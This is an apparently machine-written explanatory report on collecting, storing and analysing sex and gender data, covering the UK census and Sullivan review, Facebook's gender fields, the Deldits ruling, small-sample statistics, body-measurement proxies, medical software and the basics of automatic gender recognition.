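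Biggs takes the Scottish results as evidence that the English and Welsh total was too high. In a 2026 paper, Biggs added that most of the people classed as trans in England and Wales were heterosexual, whereas the great majority in Scotland were not. This may be another sign that people misunderstood the question, but sexual orientation is an uncertain test. Most of the trans men and women whom Albaugh and colleagues identified in Canada were straight, and they had answered a plain question about being transgender.

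Anyone writing a similar question should test it on people with limited English who are not trans, because their mistakes are the most likely to badly distort the count. Other government surveys still need a solution, since the census wording was their recommended standard too. The Office for Statistics Regulation called for further testing and told statisticians to consider Scotland's question, but warned against "knee-jerk changes" to established surveys.

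### The Sullivan review

After the dispute over the census question on gender identity, a government-commissioned review examined the companion question on sex. Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, led the *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that March. Its main recommendation was that public bodies should collect separate data on sex and gender identity (Scottish Legal News, *Review recommends collection of data on both sex and gender identity*).

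Sullivan argues that organisations have conflated sex and gender. According to Times Higher Education's *'Widespread loss' of sex data in gender question confusion*, Sullivan's review describes how "gender" began to replace "sex" in data collection in the 1990s. Publications rarely explain how they define sex, even in accredited statistics, and some include people who answered "other" in their male and female figures. Sullivan argues that this has caused a "widespread loss of data" and can put individuals, especially children, at risk.

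The argument about definitions is sound even if one rejects the rest. If a form asks for "gender" and offers "male" and "female", some trans people will give their gender and others the sex recorded at birth, and nobody can later tell which they meant. Asking about sex at birth and gender separately, as Canada's census does, solves that problem.

Critics object to how widely the review would apply the sex question and to its likely effects. The *Statement on the Sullivan Review* by TransActual, a trans campaign group, raises privacy concerns and quotes Kevin Guyan, a University of Edinburgh researcher, who called the review a "hangover" from the previous government's campaign against "wokeism in science". Guyan also objected that Sullivan and the group that did the research are "gender critical", a term for people who hold that sex cannot change and should take priority over gender identity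 in law and policy. Their views are a reason to check the review's evidence carefully, but do not show that its examples are wrong.

Keyne Walker of TransActual told Personnel Today that the Sullivan Review's recommendations would make data on sex and gender "far less reliable". The first peer-reviewed reply followed in February 2026. In it, the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) reports, researchers warned that the proposals on data and research ethics could lower the quality of research, restrict academic freedom and threaten trans people's rights.

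Reliability could suffer, depending on how trans people respond. If many of them skip a question about sex at birth, or answer it with their current gender, the data will be least accurate for the people the second question was meant to distinguish. The experiments so far don't answer this question. In an online trial with 2,634 people in Guatemala, Castorena and colleagues compared a single gender question with a two-step one. Average comfort was 9.11 out of 10 for the single question and 8.93 for the pair, a small difference but probably not due to chance. However, nearly all the participants were presumably cis, and they had an incentive to finish, so the trial doesn't show how trans people felt or how many would have dropped out.

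British practice remains unsettled. In March 2026 a Home Office minister told Parliament that departments were considering Sullivan's findings and that government statisticians were still developing new standard questions on sex and gender identity, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review* (2026). The Government Analysis Function's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* records that the statisticians began by holding seven roundtables with people who collect and publish the data. Researchers who need to run a survey before the new questions are ready could use Scotland's question about trans status, and add one about sex if the study needs it.

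## Storing, correcting and analysing the answers

Storing the answer to a gender question in a database, or reading it from there into other software, can change or lose the answer, however carefully the question was worded. The person who gave it usually has no way of noticing.

### New forms on old databases

Programmers can change a form without changing the database that stores the answers, as the organisers of CHI did when they added "other" to their volunteer form. Depending on its settings, a database that has not been updated may reject the form, leave the field blank or fill in a default. Katta Spiel half-jokingly suggested a text box for next time but, as Spiel and colleagues recall, felt uncomfortable asking for a third change.

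Facebook kept its old gender categories behind a new form, on a far larger scale. Rena Bivens, a researcher at Carleton University in Canada, traced ten years of the company's programming decisions about gender and summarised her findings in *Programming Violence*, published by Culture Digitally. When Facebook launched in 2004, its profile page had a gender field where people could choose male or female or leave it blank, so the database needed three values: 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined.

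Facebook later tried to reduce the number of blanks. In 2008 it told members to choose a gender, although what it needed was a pronoun, and gave grammar as the reason, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *He?* (2008). When Facebook did not know a member's sex, it had been announcing that the member had tagged "themself" in a photo, and a product manager objected that "themself" was not a real word. Facebook also added a compulsory male-or-female question to its sign-up page.

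In February 2014 Facebook introduced a "custom" setting with 56 more gender options, and required anyone who used it to choose "he", "she" or "they" as well. Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues found in *User Response to Facebook's Custom Gender Options* (2015) that many trans and gender-nonconforming people appreciated the new options, although the system still constrained them. Bivens then used Facebook's API, the interface through which other companies' software reads its data, to see what happened to the answers. The gender it returned depended on the pronoun. It returned "female" for someone who had chosen "gender questioning" and "she", and no gender for someone who had chosen "they".

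Bivens concluded that the database itself stored the wrong gender. The queries show what other companies received, but they don't quite prove what the database stored, because an API can translate values as it sends them, and Facebook must have kept the chosen label somewhere to display it on the profile. Bivens's explanation is that advertisers wanted binary data. Many outside programs also relied on the old values, and a new value might have broken them.

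Bivens and Oliver Haimson, a co-author of the 2019 survey guide, then examined the ten most popular English-language social media platforms of 2015, signing up first as a new member and then as a new advertiser. All ten let advertisers target people by gender. Twitter and LinkedIn never asked members for their gender but inferred one from their activity or profiles. Pinterest had a free-text gender field and no compulsory pronoun, but it also used Facebook's data for advertising, so the more inclusive field did not determine how advertisers saw its members.

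According to Meta's *User*, a reference page for developers from Facebook's parent company, Facebook's API still converts a custom gender to male or female based on the user's pronoun, and omits it if the pronoun is neutral. Advertisers can target everyone, males or females, according to Meta's *Basic Targeting*. That page uses 1 for male and 2 for female, the reverse of the codes Bivens reported, so a programmer who assumed the codes matched would swap men and women.

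When it sends data to advertisers, Facebook could omit the gender of everyone who chooses a custom option, as it already does for those who choose "they". Sending more precise genders would be a poor remedy. Bivens does not ask for this and warns that detailed records make it easier to watch people who already face violence and discrimination.

### What to store

Facebook inferred users' pronouns from their gender in 2008, and since 2014 it has done the reverse. Storing gender and pronouns in separate fields makes either guess unnecessary. A travel company, for example, could use separate fields to record that a non-binary customer goes by "they", uses no title and has a passport marked "F".

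| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sex on passport | F | Border checks |
| Gender | Non-binary | Checking for unequal treatment |
| Pronouns | They | Notes between staff |
| Title | Empty | Letters to customers who want a title |

Few systems need all four fields, and no program should fill in one from another.

If someone has not answered, the field should stay empty. A default value assigns a gender to people who never stated one, and an analyst can't later tell the default from a real answer. Programmers also have to decide what to display when a field is empty. Spiel and colleagues warned that the "other" on the CHI 2018 name badges could out people; a blank space would have been safer. Recording why a field is empty also helps, since "declined" and "never asked" mean different things. "Agender" should be stored as an answer.

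An ordinary database column holds one value per person. To record someone as both a woman and non-binary, a programmer can put each answer on its own row in a linked table, or give each category its own yes-or-no column. Written answers are easier to store in rows, but yes-or-no columns are easier to analyse. Either way, the programmer should test the whole system with a record that contains two genders, because a report or export that reads only the first value will silently drop the other.

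People's answers also change. After receiving legal non-binary status, Spiel spent more than a year documenting systems that could not record it, and found that most treated gender as fixed (*Why Are They All Obsessed with Gender?*, 2021). People should be able to edit the field themselves without losing their account, messages or purchases. This is possible only if programs do not use gender to recognise people. For instance, if a clinic matches records by name, date of birth and sex, a patient who changes their recorded sex may appear to be a new patient.

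Keeping a person's earlier answer helps researchers who need to know how that person identified at the time of a past event. But a history that shows "male" and then "female" reveals that the person is probably trans. A shop doesn't need this history, but a long-running health study may, in which case it should store the history separately from the current record.

Changing an old database takes work, but organisations have done it before. New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People* reports that most databases allowed marriages only between a man and a woman when same-sex marriage became legal in the United States, and that the redesign that followed became known as "Y2gay".

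The last decision is who can see the field. In its 2014 announcement, quoted in Language Log's *58 Facebook genders*, Facebook promised that people could choose who saw a custom gender. Access by software also needs limits, because a program can copy a whole column at once. OpenReview, a website that handles peer review for academic conferences, lets users type in their own pronouns but, according to its help page *selecting your pronouns*, does not let other programs retrieve them through the API. An organisation should also check its invoices, error logs and exported spreadsheets, where a value hidden on the main screen can still appear.

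### The Deldits judgment

In the European Union, people have a legal right to correct inaccurate data about themselves. A Hungarian case, described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), tested how this right applies to gender. VP, an Iranian, obtained refugee status in 2014 on the basis of a transgender identity, supported by certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stating that VP's gender identity was male. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female. In 2022 VP used the same certificates to ask for a correction, but the authority refused because VP had not proved that surgery had taken place.

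A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the authority to make the correction. Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a trans person's gender, so VP could not get a new legal status to present to the authority.

The Court ruled in March 2025 that the accuracy of an entry depends on why the data was collected. If the register recorded gender to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which VP lived, not the one assigned at birth. The Court left it to the Hungarian judges to check this. It added that a country cannot use its lack of a gender recognition procedure to restrict the right to correction.

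The Court also limited the evidence an authority can demand. An authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry is wrong, and a medical certificate may be enough. It may never require proof of surgery. The Court said that this requirement undermines the essence of the rights to personal integrity and private life, and that it is unnecessary for keeping a register reliable.

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), an authority can still ask for more than a person's word, so this is not quite a rule of self-identification. Someone without a medical certificate may therefore find it harder to get a correction than it should have been for VP, the applicant, who had one. The ruling also covers only public registers, so it does not settle what evidence a company may request.

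The Court's test of purpose is still useful to database designers. A field for the sex on a passport is accurate if it matches the passport, while one for self-identified gender is accurate if it matches what the person now states, so a company that records self-identified gender has no good reason to ask for documents. If a field is labelled only "gender" and nobody wrote down its purpose, there is no clear way to decide whether an entry is wrong.

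### Records that disagree

An organisation often holds, or can buy, more than one record of someone's gender, and a recent experiment shows how these can differ. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) asked 1,060 people in the United States to chat with AI systems and rate how masculine or feminine the systems seemed. The participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and keeps its own demographic records. The researchers asked participants for their gender and compared the answers with Prolific's records, which they could obtain for 1,047 people.

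The two sources differed for 34 people, or about 3%. Ten had given "male" where Prolific had "female", or the reverse. The comparison can't show why. Some of the ten may be trans men and women whose sex at birth Prolific had recorded, while others may have changed their answer since joining or clicked the wrong button.

The other 24 had chosen something other than male or female, while Prolific listed them as one or the other. In the whole experiment, 25 people chose such an answer: fifteen were non-binary, three genderfluid and one agender, and six preferred not to say. The sources therefore disagreed about everyone in this group whom the researchers could check. Although the overall match was 97%, the researchers would have had no non-binary participants to report if they had relied on Prolific's records.

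Both sources may be right, because Prolific had recorded sex and the researchers had asked about gender identity. Researchers who need participants' current gender should ask for it again, and those who buy demographic data should find out what the original question was and when people answered it. Inferred records can also conflict with people's answers. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) describes how social media platforms such as X assign people a binary gender for advertising. Database managers should label such values as inferences and never let them overwrite a person's answer.

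### Coding written answers

Researchers have to sort answers from a text box into groups, or "code" them, before analysing them. Much of this is routine. Swarthmore College gives the example of "f", "F", "female", "woman" and various misspellings, which a spreadsheet can treat as one answer. Researchers should put the codes in a new column and keep the original answers unchanged, so that others can check the decisions or group the answers differently.

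Longer answers are more expensive to code because trained people have to read them all. Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026) tried to automate this work in *In your own words*. They asked 1,004 people in the United States to describe their gender in two or three sentences. Their software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for patterns that recurred across answers. A language model then described each pattern in words, such as "mentions fluidity in gender identity", and marked which answers contained it. The method found 27 usable themes for gender. The standard categories typically explained only about 12% of the variation in these themes.

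The researchers checked 24 themes, eight of them about gender, by comparing the model's marks with human ones on 100 answers for each theme. The median agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose a human coder marks a theme in 100 of 1,000 answers, and the model also marks 100. A kappa of 0.65 means that they agree on about 94% of all the answers, mostly because both leave them unmarked. But only about 68 of the answers the model marked were also marked by the human, so the totals match even though about a third of the individual marks differ. Wang and colleagues recommend using the model alongside human coding to explore large sets of answers, and this level of agreement is good enough for that, but not for deciding which gender to record for a particular person.

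### Small groups

Even a large survey may include very few non-binary people. Fadaei and colleagues had 15, compared with 585 women and 450 men. Suppose that half of each group gave a certain answer. In a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is 4 percentage points for the women but 25 points for the 15 non-binary participants, so the true figure for the non-binary group could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Reducing that group's margin to 10 points would take 96 non-binary participants, which would mean recruiting about 6,800 people at the rate in this sample.

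The formula is unreliable when a proportion is close to zero. If none of the 15 reported a problem, the formula would give a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. But even if 18% of non-binary people had the problem, about one in twenty random samples of 15 would include nobody who had it.

Publishing the group's result separately, with its margin of error, is the most transparent choice, and it lets others combine the figures from several studies later. However, readers may remember the percentage and forget the margin. Fadaei and colleagues thought it would be irresponsible to plot such a small group beside the men and women, so they quoted some of its members instead. One non-binary participant had rated a chatbot with the caveat that the answer applied only "if we're talking specifically Man/Woman". Quotations like this can reveal a fault in a question, but not how common a view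 is.

Leaving non-binary respondents out of the analysis is simpler, but it can hide a study's most striking result. Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Gender-Based Heterogeneity in Youth Privacy-Protective Behavior for Smart Voice Assistants*, surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 about devices that respond to spoken commands. Their significance tests and statistical model included only the 241 men and boys and the 174 women and girls. They reported only average scores for the 15 non-binary respondents and the 39 whose gender was missing or undisclosed.

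The biggest gap between the male and female averages was 0.24 points on a five-point scale, for confidence in managing one's own privacy. The non-binary respondents differed far more, with an average perceived privacy risk of 4.22, against 3.59 for male and 3.56 for female respondents, and much lower trust in the devices.

Campbell and colleagues said they did not test these differences because of the size of the group. That is a sound reason for leaving the group out of the model, which estimated several relationships between attitudes at once, but a weaker one for not comparing averages. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap in perceived risk between non-binary and male respondents at 0.63 points, with a margin of about 0.27, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The respondents were volunteers, so the gap may not hold for young Canadians in general, but the same is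 true of the differences the researchers did test.

Combining groups gives larger numbers but can hide differences between them. In the Canadian survey, non-binary respondents rated the devices' benefits 2.10 on average, while those with no stated gender rated them 3.16. Merging the two into an "other" group would have produced an average of 2.87, close to the female average of 2.92, and hidden the non-binary result. People who decline to state a gender may be men, women or anything else, so they should not go into a non-binary group. Fadaei and colleagues could more reasonably have combined their non-binary, genderfluid and agender participants, but that group would have had only 19 people and a margin of error of 22 points.

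Statistical pooling is a compromise between separate and combined results. It moves a small group's result towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is smaller:

pooled estimate = w × group's result + (1 − w) × overall result

Here w = B/(B + S), where B measures how much the true results vary between groups and S how much a group's result varies by chance. Suppose 12 of 15 non-binary people (80%) report a problem, compared with 50% of everyone, and the true rates for different genders typically lie about 10 points from the overall rate. Then B is 0.1², or 0.01, and S is 0.25/15, or about 0.017. This makes w about 0.375 and the pooled estimate 61%. For a group of 585 women, w would be 0.96, so pooling would barely change their result.

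Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average if the assumption about B is right. But if 80% of non-binary people do have the problem, pooling hides most of the difference. A survey with three or four gender groups contains little information about B, so the analyst mostly has to assume its value. Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should therefore publish the unpooled one beside it.

Publishing any result for a very small group can expose its members. Organisations often withhold small numbers, and Swarthmore College's sample wording includes a promise to do so. Withholding one number may not be enough. If an office reports that 60 staff answered a survey, including 33 women and 24 men, anyone can work out that the remaining group has three people. If it also publishes average job satisfaction for all staff, for the women and for the men, a reader can calculate the average for those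 three. To prevent this, the office has to hide a second figure too or round them all.

The risk of identifying someone depends on whether readers know who took part. Fadaei and colleagues reported that one participant was agender, which reveals little in a national sample of strangers. The same detail in a report on a single office could identify a colleague. But if every office withholds its small groups, non-binary staff never appear in the published results. An employer with several offices can avoid this by publishing one combined figure.

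## Measuring the body instead of using gender as a proxy

Some designers ask for users' gender because they want to know something about the body. A fitness app may use the answer to estimate how much energy a person burns, and a hospital's software may use it to decide whether a blood test result is normal. In these cases gender is a proxy for a physical trait, and the HCI guidelines recommend measuring the trait itself, such as a hormone level.

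A two-value field is a poor substitute for a measurement because men's and women's bodies overlap in most respects, and because the field has to stand for several traits that do not always go together. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) gives the example of women before and after the menopause, who are all marked "F" in their medical records although their oestrogen levels differ. A trans man who takes testosterone may have a typically male hormone level and a cervix. Changing his marker from "F" to "M" makes it more accurate about his hormones but less accurate about his organs.

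### Eye spacing and virtual reality headsets

The lenses of a virtual reality headset should line up with the wearer's pupils. On the HTC Vive, the wearer can set the lenses between 60.5 and 74.4 mm apart. Stanney and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Reality Is Sexist*, measured the eye spacing of 15 men and 15 women who tried this headset. The men averaged 65.3 mm and the women 62.6 mm.

That difference is real, but gender is still a weak guide to any one person's eye spacing. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variation that group membership explains is

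(D/2)² / ((D/2)² + s²)

where D is the difference between the two averages and s is the standard deviation within each group, a measure of how much its members vary. Here D is 2.7 mm and s is about 3.3 mm, so gender explains about 15% of the variation. Someone who guessed the overall average for everybody would typically be wrong by 3.5 mm. Guessing from gender reduces the typical error only to 3.3 mm.

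Gender is such a weak proxy for the distance between a person's pupils that using it to choose headsets can cause more errors than ignoring it. Stanney and colleagues estimated that the Vive headset does not fit about 35% of women and 16% of men. Suppose a company employs 100 women and 100 men, and orders a narrower headset for all the women and the Vive for all the men. 65 women would get a narrower headset they did not need and 16 men would get a Vive that did not fit, for a total of 81 errors. Buying the Vive for everyone would have caused 51. Measuring the distance between each person's pupils would avoid both kinds of error.

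Stanney and colleagues investigated whether poor headset fit explains why women more often report cybersickness, the motion sickness that virtual reality can cause. In their first experiment, 30 people wearing headsets rode a virtual rollercoaster for 20 minutes, while 16 others watched it on a television. Everyone rated symptoms such as nausea on a standard questionnaire immediately afterwards and every 15 minutes for an hour. Among the television viewers, men and women scored about the same. Among the headset wearers, women averaged 52 points immediately afterwards and men 25. An hour later, women averaged 31 and men 3.

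The headset fitted all 15 men but not five of the women. Four of those five also had a history of motion sickness, and they averaged 67 points after an hour. Of the traits measured, poor fit best predicted lasting sickness.

Because no man had a poor fit, the experiment could not fully separate the effect of fit from other differences between men and women. The researchers therefore recruited 120 more people, deliberately including men whom the headset did not fit, and combined their results with those of the first 30. Among the 85 people with a good fit, men and women did not differ significantly, and both recovered within an hour. Among the 62 with a poor fit, only women with a history of motion sickness were still noticeably ill after an hour. They averaged 30 points, against 1 for comparable men.

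This is good evidence that better-fitting headsets would help some women, but it does not show that fit explains the whole difference between women and men. The combined data still showed an overall effect of gender, and fit mattered only in combination with gender and motion sickness history. Women whose headsets fit well also scored somewhat higher than comparable men straight after the ride, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The researchers suggest that women with a poor fit suffered more because their eyes were further outside the headset's range, but the average gap between these women and men was only 1.4 mm.

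Other research does not settle the matter. MacArthur, Grinberg and colleagues (2021), in *You're Making Me Sick*, reviewed 71 publications on gender and cybersickness and found that differences in equipment, tasks and content confounded the comparisons. But manufacturers do not need to wait for an answer, because a headset with the lens spacing Stanney and colleagues recommend, adjustable from about 50 to 77 mm, can be fitted without knowing the wearer's gender.

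### A worked example with energy use

Diet and fitness calculators estimate resting energy use, the energy a body consumes while doing nothing. Mifflin, St Jeor and colleagues (1990), in *A new predictive equation for resting energy expenditure in healthy individuals*, measured it in 498 people and fitted a formula that is still in clinical use:

energy (kcal a day) = 10 × weight (kg) + 6.25 × height (cm) − 5 × age (years) + c

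The constant c is 5 for males and −161 for females. For a 30-year-old who weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall, the formula gives 1,617.5 kcal as a male and 1,451.5 kcal as a female. The difference is always 166 kcal, whatever the person's build.

Much of that difference probably reflects lean mass, meaning everything in the body except fat, because men on average have more of it at the same weight. Mifflin and colleagues also published a formula that uses only lean mass:

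energy = 413 + 19.7 × lean mass (kg)

If two women both match the description above, but one has 45 kg of lean mass and the other has 55 kg, the formula with a sex term gives them the same result. The lean-mass formula gives results 197 kcal apart, which is more than the gap between the male and female versions of the other formula.

Replacing sex with lean mass does not guarantee a better estimate. The formula with sex, weight, height and age explained 71% of the variation in the people Mifflin and colleagues measured, while lean mass alone explained 64%. Published lean-mass formulas also give different estimates for someone with 52 kg of lean mass.

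| Formula | Calculation | Result (kcal a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Mifflin and colleagues | 413 + 19.7 × 52 | 1,437 |
| Katch-McArdle | 370 + 21.6 × 52 | 1,493 |
| Cunningham | 501.6 + 21.6 × 52 | 1,625 |

The highest and lowest results are 187 kcal apart, so the choice of formula can matter more than the choice between "male" and "female".

Sex can still influence a formula that doesn't use it as an input, as the history of the last formula shows. *A reanalysis of the factors influencing basal metabolic rate in normal adults* (Cunningham, 1980) used data on 223 people from a study published in 1919. Lean mass explained 70% of the variation in their energy use, and adding age, height, sex and weight raised this only to 73%. Cunningham concluded that lean mass could replace the separate tables for men and women. But the 1919 study had not reported lean mass, so Cunningham had estimated it from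 each person's sex, age and weight.

For the 30-year-old in the example, that method gives 55.7 kg of lean mass for a man and 45.9 kg for a woman. With these values, Cunningham's formula gives a difference of 211 kcal a day, more than the 166 kcal it was supposed to make unnecessary. Cunningham argued that the method did not bias the analysis, but also called for a comparison with measured lean mass. A designer who wants to remove sex from a calculation therefore has to check where each of the other inputs comes from.

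### Body-composition scales

Many smart bathroom scales estimate lean mass partly from sex, although they appear to measure it directly. The scale passes a small current through the body. Lean tissue is mostly water, which conducts electricity, so the body's resistance indicates roughly how much lean tissue there is. The body's uneven shape and composition complicate the calculation, so researchers measure the lean mass of a group of people by another method, such as a low-dose X-ray scan, and fit an equation that predicts it from resistance, height, weight and usually sex.

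*This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* quotes a published equation that adds 4.229 kg to the estimate of lean mass if the user is a man. For someone who weighs 70 kg, this lowers the body fat reading by 6 percentage points. If an app then uses that lean mass in the formula by Mifflin and colleagues, its estimate of energy use rises by 83 kcal. An app that stopped asking for sex but took its data from a scale using this equation would still keep half of the 166 kcal difference that asking for sex had produced.

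Kendra Albert, who is non-binary and wrote the paper with Maggie Delano, came across the problem on a Withings scale. To create a profile, the user had to choose a picture of a person in trousers or one in a skirt. When Delano changed Albert's profile from the skirt to the trousers, Albert's body fat reading fell by 10 percentage points. This was an informal test with one person, and Withings does not publish its equations, but it shows how much the choice could affect the reading.

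Neither reading was necessarily right. On the company's page for researchers, Albert and Delano found one study that had tested the body fat estimates of a Withings scale. The estimates had an average error of more than 25% compared with a laboratory method that itself relies on assumptions about body density.

The paper considers three remedies:

- Use one equation for everybody. This is easy, because manufacturers can refit the equation to data they already have, but it makes the readings less accurate on average.
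- Offer a third, neutral option that uses an equation without sex. People who prefer the existing options keep their accuracy. A third button without a new equation behind it would change nothing.
- Replace sex with the traits it stands for, such as body shape or hormone status, once research has shown which ones matter.

Until manufacturers change their scales, Albert and Delano advise trans, non-binary and intersex users to choose "male" if their testosterone is in the usual male range and "female" if not. Testosterone changes how much muscle and fat a person has, so a trans man who has taken it for some time may get a more accurate reading with "male" than with "female". They advise everyone to use the scale to track changes over time and not to rely on the number itself.

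### Airport body scanners

Even a machine that examines the body directly can use gender as a proxy. An airport body scanner makes an image of the traveller, and its software checks the image for anything unexpected, such as a hidden weapon. What counts as unexpected depends on the shape of the body. According to *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), officers at American airports supplied this information by pressing a button for male or female depending on how the traveller looked. The software therefore relied on an officer's guess about gender, which might not match the traveller's gender or body.

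In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock describes going through such a scanner at Detroit's airport in June 2017. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and non-binary, could not pass under either setting, because the female setting was likely to flag the groin and the male setting the chest. According to MIT News, the scanners almost always picked out Costanza-Chock for a hand search, and Black women's hair could cause similar trouble. DNA Magazine's *Airport Body Scanners Aren't Programmed For Trans People* reports that a scanner at Melbourne airport flagged the private areas of Jade Darko, a trans woman, who then refused a search.

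Pacific Standard's *The TSA's Technology Is Discriminating Against Trans People* reported that the creator of the scanning technology called the button unnecessary and ineffective. In March 2022, TSA announced software that would work without it, with $18.6 million in funding (TSA, 2022). TSA later promised to install the software nationwide by the end of June 2023 and expected it to halve false alarms for all travellers. This forecast covered the whole update, so it does not show how many false alarms the button had caused.

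It is unclear whether every American scanner works without the button in 2026. In January 2025, 18 months after the deadline, the agency's page for trans travellers still described the installation as upcoming, but the page may have been out of date.

New software would not remove gender from the checkpoint entirely. Under the rules on that page, if the scanner raised an alarm, an officer of the traveller's apparent gender would normally do any pat-down, unless the traveller asked for someone else. The choice of officer affects the traveller's dignity, not the detection of weapons, so the officer should ask what the traveller prefers. In May 2022 TSA also introduced less invasive checks for people whose alarm was in a sensitive area, which helped travellers before any new software arrived.

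### Sex in medical software

Medical software usually takes a patient's sex from an electronic health record, where the field may contain the sex recorded at birth, on a driving licence or on an insurance policy. In the journal version of *Sex Trouble*, Albert and Delano call this "sex confusion". Before hospitals had separate fields for gender, some trans patients changed the sex on their record so that staff would treat them with respect. An "F" may therefore mean different things in different hospitals' data.

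Albert and Delano examined 28 studies that applied machine learning to health records. Almost all used a male-or-female field, and most did not meaningfully distinguish sex from gender. For example, a 2017 study of suicide risk reported that "gender" helped to predict suicide attempts. The hospital system that supplied the data began collecting gender identity only that year, so the researchers had almost certainly used sex. Trans people have a much higher risk of suicide, which the model could not take into account.

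Software that predicts who is likely to catch HIV, so that doctors can offer them preventive medicine, has a similar weakness. Most of the models started with hundreds of variables and kept the most useful ones, and nearly all came to rely heavily on an "M" in the sex field. One study reported that its model found no cases among women, but some of the patients it identified may have been trans women recorded as male, and nobody could tell from the data. Albert and Delano did not test how accurate these models were for trans patients, so their paper identifies a likely source of error without measuring its size.

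Similar problems occur in simpler tools that doctors use every day. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined 821 tools on MDCalc, a website where doctors enter a patient's details and get a score or a risk estimate. Only 84 used sex or gender, and all of those offered just two options. The reviewers rated 28 of the 84 as having a high potential impact on care.

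In 16 of these tools, the label did not match the answers. Fifteen asked for "gender" and offered "male" and "female". This may do little harm if the doctor can work out what the tool requires, but that can be hard. Deb and colleagues looked up the original studies behind the tools. Seventy explicitly mentioned sex or gender, and 55 of those took it from medical records. A doctor who wants to enter a trans patient's details correctly may therefore be trying to match a definition that the original researchers never had.

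### Reasons to keep a sex field

Measuring the body directly takes more effort than ticking a box. Measuring resting energy use requires special equipment, and a hormone test requires a blood sample. Direct measurement can also be more intrusive. Someone who doesn't mind choosing "male" on a bathroom scale may not want to tell its manufacturer about hormone treatment or surgery. For a rough estimate in a consumer app, an optional sex field with a clear explanation may be the better choice.

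Sex can also improve a prediction even when nobody knows why it does. Suppose a disease is twice as common in women, and the cause might be hormones, chromosomes, working conditions or the way doctors diagnose it. Researchers cannot replace sex with the right measurement until they know the cause. Until then, leaving sex out of a model could mean missing patients who need treatment.

*Sex in the medical machine* (2025) examined three uses of separate models for men and women in Alzheimer's disease research. It found that readers are likely to take the sex categories as evidence of a biological cause, even when the models were meant only to predict. This can draw attention away from social explanations. It is a reason to describe the sex variable carefully, but not necessarily to remove it. Researchers can report how much accuracy their model loses without the variable and leave it out if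 the loss is small.

A doctor who has to use an existing calculator can enter the patient's details twice, once as male and once as female. The choice matters only if the two results lead to different treatments, in which case the patient needs a closer look.

### Recording organs, hormones and sex separately

Hospitals can record a patient's sex without using it as a proxy for other facts about the patient. Albert and Delano recommend recording the facts doctors use, including an "organ inventory", which lists the organs a patient has. Doctors can then consult the relevant entry for each decision.

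| Decision | What to look up |
|---|---|
| Whether to invite the patient for cervical screening | Whether the patient has a cervix |
| Whether a testosterone result is normal | Hormone treatment and earlier results |
| How to fill in a risk calculator | Sex recorded at birth, hormones or organs, depending on the calculator |
| How to bill the insurer | Sex on the insurance policy |
| How to address the patient | Name and pronouns |

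Adding a gender field beside sex at birth is not enough to achieve this. Albert and Delano describe a campaign in which the US health service for military veterans encouraged trans patients not to change their recorded birth sex because it was important to their care. Staff would use the gender field mainly to address patients respectfully. A doctor could still assume the wrong hormone level for a trans woman who has taken oestrogen for years.

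Detailed records take time to create, and medical staff already spend a lot of time on data entry. Software can reduce this work by filling in the usual organs for most patients and letting staff confirm or correct them. The record should show which entries someone has confirmed and when, because organs and hormone levels change.

Many hospitals have not filled in even the simpler fields. *When algorithms infer gender*, a December 2025 article, cites a study of 1.5 million patients at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Every patient had a legal sex on record, but only 20% had information on gender identity or sex at birth. In Ontario, doctors had recorded gender identity for just 0.8% of nearly 400,000 primary care patients. Researchers who want to use these fields will have to collect much of the data themselves, and Albert and Delano suggest surveying a representative sample of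 patients.

Separate fields also give staff more chances to make mistakes. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* (2021) describes nine patients at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago whose recorded legal sex, sex at birth and gender identity did not make sense together. After reading the full records, the researchers concluded that six were cis and three were trans. One cis woman's record gave her husband's first name as her preferred name. She also took a medicine that trans women often use, and the researchers thought staff might have concluded from this that she was trans and changed her entries. Software can flag such contradictions, but staff should settle them by asking the patient.

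## How automatic gender recognition works and how often it errs

Automatic gender recognition (AGR) infers a person's gender without asking them, and most systems return either "male" or "female".

### From a face to a label

Most AGR software works on faces. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, divide the process into four steps:

1. Find the face. The software locates a face in the picture and cuts away the rest.
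2. Standardise it. The software resizes and aligns the face so that it can compare one picture with another, and evens out brightness and contrast.
3. Turn it into numbers. Some systems measure the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes. Others record patterns of light and dark across the whole face.
4. Classify it. A classifier compares the numbers with patterns from labelled examples and returns a label, often with a score between 0 and 1.

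The classifier learns those patterns by training on thousands of labeled faces. It predicts a label for each face, and when a prediction is wrong, the training process adjusts the classifier's settings to bring the prediction closer to the label. After enough rounds, the classifier can label new faces by their resemblance to those in the training set.

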